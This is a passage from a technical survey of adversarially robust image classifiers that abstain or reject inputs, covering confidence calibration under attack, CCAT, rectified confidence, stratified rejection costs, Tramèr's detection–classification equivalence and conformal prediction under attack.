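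A small span can also be a sign of low confidence. Excluding the unreliable result, the five CIFAR-10 networks with the smallest spans are also the five most underconfident. A network that gives every image the same probabilities has a span of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which images to reject. The span measures how stable a score is, but a selective classifier also needs a score that separates correct predictions from incorrect ones.

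The calibration results agree with the earlier evidence from *RobustBench*. On clean images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and seven of the eight ImageNet networks were underconfident. The attack that raises confidence made only five of the CIFAR-10 networks and four of the ImageNet networks overconfident on average. This attack doesn't change the predicted labels, so the finding doesn't extend to attacks that also cause errors.

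Ledda and colleagues also added 800 images from CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had never seen, and attacked only these, to make them look familiar. On five of six networks, the AUROC for separating the unfamiliar images and the test images fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. On the sixth, which has the largest span, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so the unfamiliar images usually looked more familiar than the test images. By comparison, the team cites its earlier work on networks without adversarial training, where even a small budget could make a network more confident on unfamiliar images than on any normal one. Adversarial training therefore seems to limit the damage, but at 8/255 confidence still becomes much less useful for detecting unfamiliar images.

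### What a fair test has to attack

A selective classifier can fail under attack by accepting an error or by rejecting an image it would have classified correctly. Let *c*(*x*) be the confidence and τ the threshold. The two failures call for different attacks:

- To produce an accepted error, the attacker looks for a permitted image *x*′ with a wrong label and *c*(*x*′) ≥ τ.
- To force a rejection, the attacker looks for a permitted *x*′ with *c*(*x*′) < τ.

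Ordinary PGD does not target the confidence score. The errors it finds may have low confidence, in which case the system would reject them. Testing with PGD alone can therefore make abstention look safer than it is.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and found ways to evade all of them. Many failed even when the attacker did not know which detector was in use.

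The threshold should also be set on clean images and stay fixed, since a real system can't recalibrate on images it doesn't know have been attacked. The test should combine the results of several attacks for each image, as AutoAttack does.

### Training towards uniform confidence

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT; Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) presents a training method and a test, both designed around rejection. AT trains the network to assign full confidence to the true label everywhere within the budget. CCAT instead trains it to lower its confidence as the image moves away from the original, so that a threshold can reject attacked images.

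During training, the attack maximizes the probability of the most likely wrong class. The target label for the attacked image is a mixture of the true label and equal probabilities for all *K* classes:

$$\tilde y=\lambda\cdot\text{one-hot}(y)+\frac{1-\lambda}{K},\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\|\delta\|_\infty/\epsilon\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes the target for the true class fall quickly as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, a perturbation of a tenth of the budget gives λ = 0.35 and a target of 0.41. At half the budget, the target is about 0.10, the same as for every other class. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their usual labels, so the network is still trained to be confident on them.

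A small example shows how this could avoid the conflict between robustness and accuracy. Suppose the data consist of two points exactly ε apart with different labels, and one of them makes up 30% of the data. AT trains the classifier to predict each point's label at both points, so the best it can do is misclassify the rarer point, for an error of 30%. CCAT trains it to predict the correct label at each point and to give an uncertain prediction after a perturbation of size ε. The best classifier under CCAT makes no errors, because it does not have to classify the perturbed points correctly.

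The test sets the threshold so that the system rejects at most 1% of the correctly classified clean images. It then runs seven attacks, most of which maximize confidence in a wrong class, with up to 50 random restarts and 5,000 steps. The robust error is the share of errors among the images that an attacker can get past the threshold. The table gives this error on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with rejection applied to every method.

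| Attack | AT | TRADES | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18.3 | 13.2 | 6.7 |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.03 (used in training) | 59.9 | 43.5 | 68.4 |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.06 | 90.3 | 81.0 | 92.4 |
| ℓ2, budget 2 | 98.3 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| ℓ1, budget 24 | 98.0 | 96.9 | 58.8 |
| ℓ0, at most 10 changed pixels | 72.3 | 36.9 | 23.0 |

CCAT has by far the lowest error on clean images and does best against perturbations measured in other norms, which none of the three networks was trained on. But it does worst against the attack it was trained on. TRADES has an advantage because its network has about ten times as many weights. On SVHN, CCAT has a lower error than AT on the training attack too, at 39.1% against 48.3%.

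The SVHN results also show why one attack isn't enough. The strongest single run against CCAT gave an error of 23.6%, and combining all the runs raised it to 39.1%. For a version of AT trained on half clean images, the strongest run gave 52.1% and the combination 56.0%. CCAT's loss surface is harder for an attacker to search, so a limited test overstates its robustness more than it does AT's. Later attacks reduced CCAT's measured robustness further.

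### Confidence and a second score that corrects it

Those later results come from *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, by Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2022). They propose that the ideal score would be the probability the network gives to the true label, which they call true confidence. Among predictions with an ordinary confidence above ½, a threshold of ½ on true confidence separates every correct prediction from every wrong one. This is because a correct prediction gives the true label more than half the probability, while a wrong one gives more than half to another label and leaves less than half for the true one.

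They compared the two scores on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under PGD-10, with thresholds that reject at most 5% of the correctly classified images. Without rejection, the network's accuracy was 53.6%. Rejecting by ordinary confidence raised accuracy among accepted images to 57.2%, while rejecting by true confidence raised it to 88.8%. These figures imply that ordinary confidence led to the rejection of only about 18% of the misclassified images.

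A working system has to estimate true confidence, because computing it requires the true label. Pang and colleagues add a second output *A*(*x*), between 0 and 1, and multiply it by the confidence to get the rectified confidence. The ideal *A* is 1 for a correct prediction and below 1 for a wrong one. They prove that if *A* is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and the confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), the rectified confidence is above ½ for correct predictions and below ½ for wrong ones.

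With ξ = 0.2, the confidence must exceed 0.56 and *A* may be off by up to 0.1. A correct prediction with a confidence of 0.6 then has a rectified confidence of at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If a prediction with the same confidence is wrong, the true label has a probability of at most 0.4, so the ideal *A* is at most 0.67. Adding the error of 0.1 gives a rectified confidence of at most 0.6 × 0.77 = 0.46.

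The theorem gives no protection where the attacker also fools *A*, and nobody can check *A*'s error on a new image without the true label. Pang and colleagues estimate how hard *A*'s task is by treating it as classification. With ξ = 0.1, it resembles a 20-class problem, and they guess that 70% to 90% of unattacked CIFAR test images would meet the theorem's condition.

The next table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images, again with at most 5% of correct predictions rejected. The attack budget is 8/255. The multi-target attack aims at individual wrong classes, and GAMA is a stronger gradient attack with two versions.

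| Training and score | Clean | PGD-100 | Multi-target | GAMA-PGD | GAMA-FW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, confidence | 86.1 | 57.6 | 53.7 | 56.9 | 50.9 |
| TRADES, rectified | 86.5 | 58.5 | 54.8 | 57.9 | 51.5 |
| CCAT, confidence | 92.4 | 51.7 | 34.2 | 49.8 | 38.0 |
| CCAT, rectified | 94.1 | 53.9 | 36.5 | 51.3 | 40.7 |
| AT, rectified | 86.9 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 54.1 |

Compared with PGD-100, the multi-target attack lowers the result by 17 points for CCAT but only four for TRADES. Much of CCAT's apparent robustness at this budget therefore depended on which attack was used.

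The rectified score improves on plain confidence in almost every case, but usually by only about a point. For AT under PGD-100, the gain is from 57.3% to 58.2%, and AUROC rises from 0.768 to 0.776. A gain of more than 30 points is possible with true confidence, so the second output recovers very little of it. Several more elaborate detectors, which examine the network's internal features, did worse than plain confidence, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.66.

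The attacks in the table try to fool the classifier and ignore the rejection rule. Pang and colleagues also tried five attacks that try to fool the classifier and avoid rejection at once, with 500 steps and ten restarts, and report that their method still did better than the alternatives. In another test, they looked for the smallest perturbation that caused an error and also gave the image a higher confidence score than half of the training images had. On CIFAR-10, this perturbation was about 2.6 times as large as the smallest one needed only to cause an error.

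In their test under AutoAttack, AT with the rectified score had an accuracy of 48.6% without rejection and 84.3% among accepted images, but the 84.3% is probably misleading. AutoAttack is a stronger attack than PGD-100, yet accuracy among accepted images was 26 points higher than under PGD-100. This is probably because AutoAttack returns the unperturbed image when it fails, so all the correct predictions kept their clean scores and were much easier to tell from the errors.

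### Rejection with a price

None of these figures measures the harm an attacker can do by forcing rejections. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) point out that rejecting an image that could have been classified has a downside. For example, a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to take over.

They found that CCAT is very vulnerable to this kind of attack. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, it rejected only 1.8% of clean test images, and its robust accuracy was 75.5% under a measure that doesn't count rejecting a perturbed image as an error. But for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected some version perturbed by 0.02 or less. An attacker with a twentieth of the budget could have made it reject nearly every image. This happens because the training rule steeply lowers the target confidence for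 even the smallest perturbations.

Chen and colleagues assign each rejection a loss that depends on the size *r* of the perturbation, for example the ramp (1 − *r*/ε)<sup>*t*</sup>. With *t* = 1 and a budget ε of 8/255, rejecting a clean image incurs a loss of 1, the same as an error. The loss falls to 0.75 for rejecting an image perturbed by 2/255 and to 0 for one perturbed by 8/255. The total robust loss is the largest loss an attacker can cause on each image, through either an error or a rejection, averaged over all images.

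Since the right cost of rejection depends on the application, they also propose reporting a curve. At each point α on the curve, the classifier must label an image correctly after any perturbation up to αε. For perturbations between αε and ε, it may either label the image correctly or reject it. At α = 1, the curve gives ordinary robust accuracy. At α = 0, rejecting a perturbed image does not count as an error. With the linear ramp, the total robust loss is the average robust error along the curve.

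Their own method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), takes a robust network trained with AT or TRADES and decides which images to reject without using the confidence score. For each new image, it uses PGD to look for an image within a distance of δε that gets a different label. If it finds one, it rejects the new image, and otherwise it returns the network's label.

For two classes, they prove that the error of this rule at the point α is at most the robust error of the underlying network at the budget

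$$\epsilon'=\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\,\epsilon,\;(1-\delta)\,\epsilon\}$$

If the attacker moves an image by at most αε, every image CPR checks lies within (α + δ)ε of the original. A network that is robust at that distance labels all of these images correctly, so CPR accepts. If the attacker moves the image by the full ε and CPR still accepts, the network gives the same label to every image within δε of the attacked one. One of these images is (1 − δ)ε from the original, and the robust network labels it correctly, so the shared label is correct.

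With a budget of 8/255 and α = δ = ¼, an underlying network that is robust at 6/255 gives a system that classifies correctly for perturbations up to 2/255 and never accepts an error for perturbations up to 8/255.

On CIFAR-10, CPR reduced the total robust loss by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, for several cost functions and under attacks designed to defeat it. It needs a PGD search for every image it classifies, which makes it much slower than applying a threshold. The proof also assumes that the search finds a differently labelled neighbour whenever there is one. PGD can miss it, and CPR then accepts an image it should have rejected. Masked gradients would therefore be as much of a problem for CPR as they are in testing.

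### How much rejection can add

With δ = ½ and α = 0, the formula for CPR gives ε′ = ε/2. A classifier that is robust at half the budget can therefore be turned into a selective classifier that is robust at the full budget, if rejecting perturbed images carries no penalty. Tramèr (2021) had already proved this and its converse in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. The converse limits what rejection can achieve.

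His definition of success requires the system to accept and correctly label the clean image, and to either reject or correctly label every image within ε of it. Given such a system, one can build a classifier that never rejects and is equally robust at ε/2. If the system accepts an image, the classifier uses the system's label. If the system rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 for an image that the system accepts and uses that image's label.

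This works when the attacker moves the original image by at most ε/2. The original is then within the search distance and the system accepts it, so the search always finds an accepted image. Any image it finds is at most ε from the original, and the system never accepts a wrong label within that distance.

The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The search is far too slow to be practical with a deep network. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr notes that data seem to limit robustness more than computing time does, as the theorem by Schmidt and colleagues suggests. A claim about a detector should therefore be as surprising as a claim to have built the classifier it implies.

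His example is a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Such a detector would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known classifier without extra data had about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Later attacks had completely broken many of these detectors.

Tsipras and colleagues' networks from 2018 give a rough idea of how much rejection could add. Robust accuracy was 41.9% for the network trained and attacked at 8/255, and 57.8% for the one trained and attacked at 4/255. Rejection could therefore raise robust accuracy at 8/255 by at most about 16 points, unless someone also found a better classifier at 4/255.

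Even that gain would require rejecting many clean images that the network labels correctly. The selective classifier in Tramèr's construction rejects every clean image that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. It would correctly accept 57.8% of clean images, while the underlying network labels 86.5% correctly. CCAT's 75.5% on MNIST passes the test easily, because it implies a classifier with only 75.5% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2, and AT does far better even at 0.3.

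Pang and colleagues report accuracy among accepted images, which can't be converted directly into Tramèr's measure. A system can raise its accuracy among accepted images by accepting very few of them, but Tramèr's definition counts every rejected clean image as an error.

The limits on classifiers carry over to detectors as well. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier can be both very accurate and robust at a certain budget, so no detector can be at twice that budget. (Tramèr's paper gives half the budget here, but his theorem implies twice.)

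### Abstaining more on clean images

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that a trade-off remains when the classifier doesn't change. They fix the decision boundary between two classes and enlarge the region in which the system abstains. Their nominal error counts clean inputs that the system misclassifies or rejects, and their adversarial error counts attacked inputs that it accepts and misclassifies. Enlarging the region raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error, wherever the added region lies.

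For example, let two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The boundary is at 0, and the attacker can move each input by 0.5 towards it.

| Abstain if the input is within | Nominal error | Clean errors accepted | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never abstain) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 6.7% |

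The nominal error rises because the system rejects more inputs, even though it accepts fewer misclassified clean inputs. Al Makdah and colleagues point out that this differs from the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training causes. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, since only the nominal error includes rejections. It doesn't rule out a better confidence score that achieves the same adversarial error while rejecting fewer clean inputs.

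For a single input feature, they also derive a condition for the best abstention region. Moving any edge of the region outwards by a small amount should give the same reduction in adversarial error per unit of added nominal error. If the reduction per unit were larger at one edge than at another, extending the region at the first edge and shrinking it at the second would improve the trade-off.

### Sets of labels as an alternative

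A system can also indicate uncertainty by returning several labels. Split conformal prediction sets some labelled images aside for calibration and records 1 − *p*<sub>y</sub> for each, where *p*<sub>y</sub> is the probability the classifier assigns to the true label. For a target coverage of 90%, it sets *Q* to roughly the 90th percentile of these values. The prediction set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 1 − *Q*. If *Q* is 0.7, an image with class probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 gets the first two labels.

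The set contains the true label at least 90% of the time if the calibration images and the new ones are exchangeable (roughly, if they come from the same source). Coverage here means how often the set contains the true label, not the share of inputs a selective classifier accepts. An attack on the new images breaks exchangeability, so coverage can fall below 90%.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attack the calibration images as well as the test images. This lowers the probabilities of the true labels and raises *Q*, so the prediction sets grow and coverage increases. If both attacks have the same strength, the calibration and test images are exchangeable again and the coverage guarantee holds.

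Usually nobody knows in advance how strong the attack will be. Qian and Xing therefore accept a tolerance, such as coverage between 87% and 93% for a target of 90%, and show that a suitable calibration attack achieves this over a range of attack strengths. A stronger calibration attack shifts this range upwards without widening it. Calibrating for strong attacks therefore makes the prediction sets unnecessarily large on clean images.

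They also find that adversarial training makes the sets smaller, and so more informative. This fits the evidence that robust networks keep more probability on the true label under attack. But all their experiments use a one-step attack for training, calibration and testing. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way may have no robustness to PGD, so coverage and set sizes could both be considerably worse under a stronger attack.
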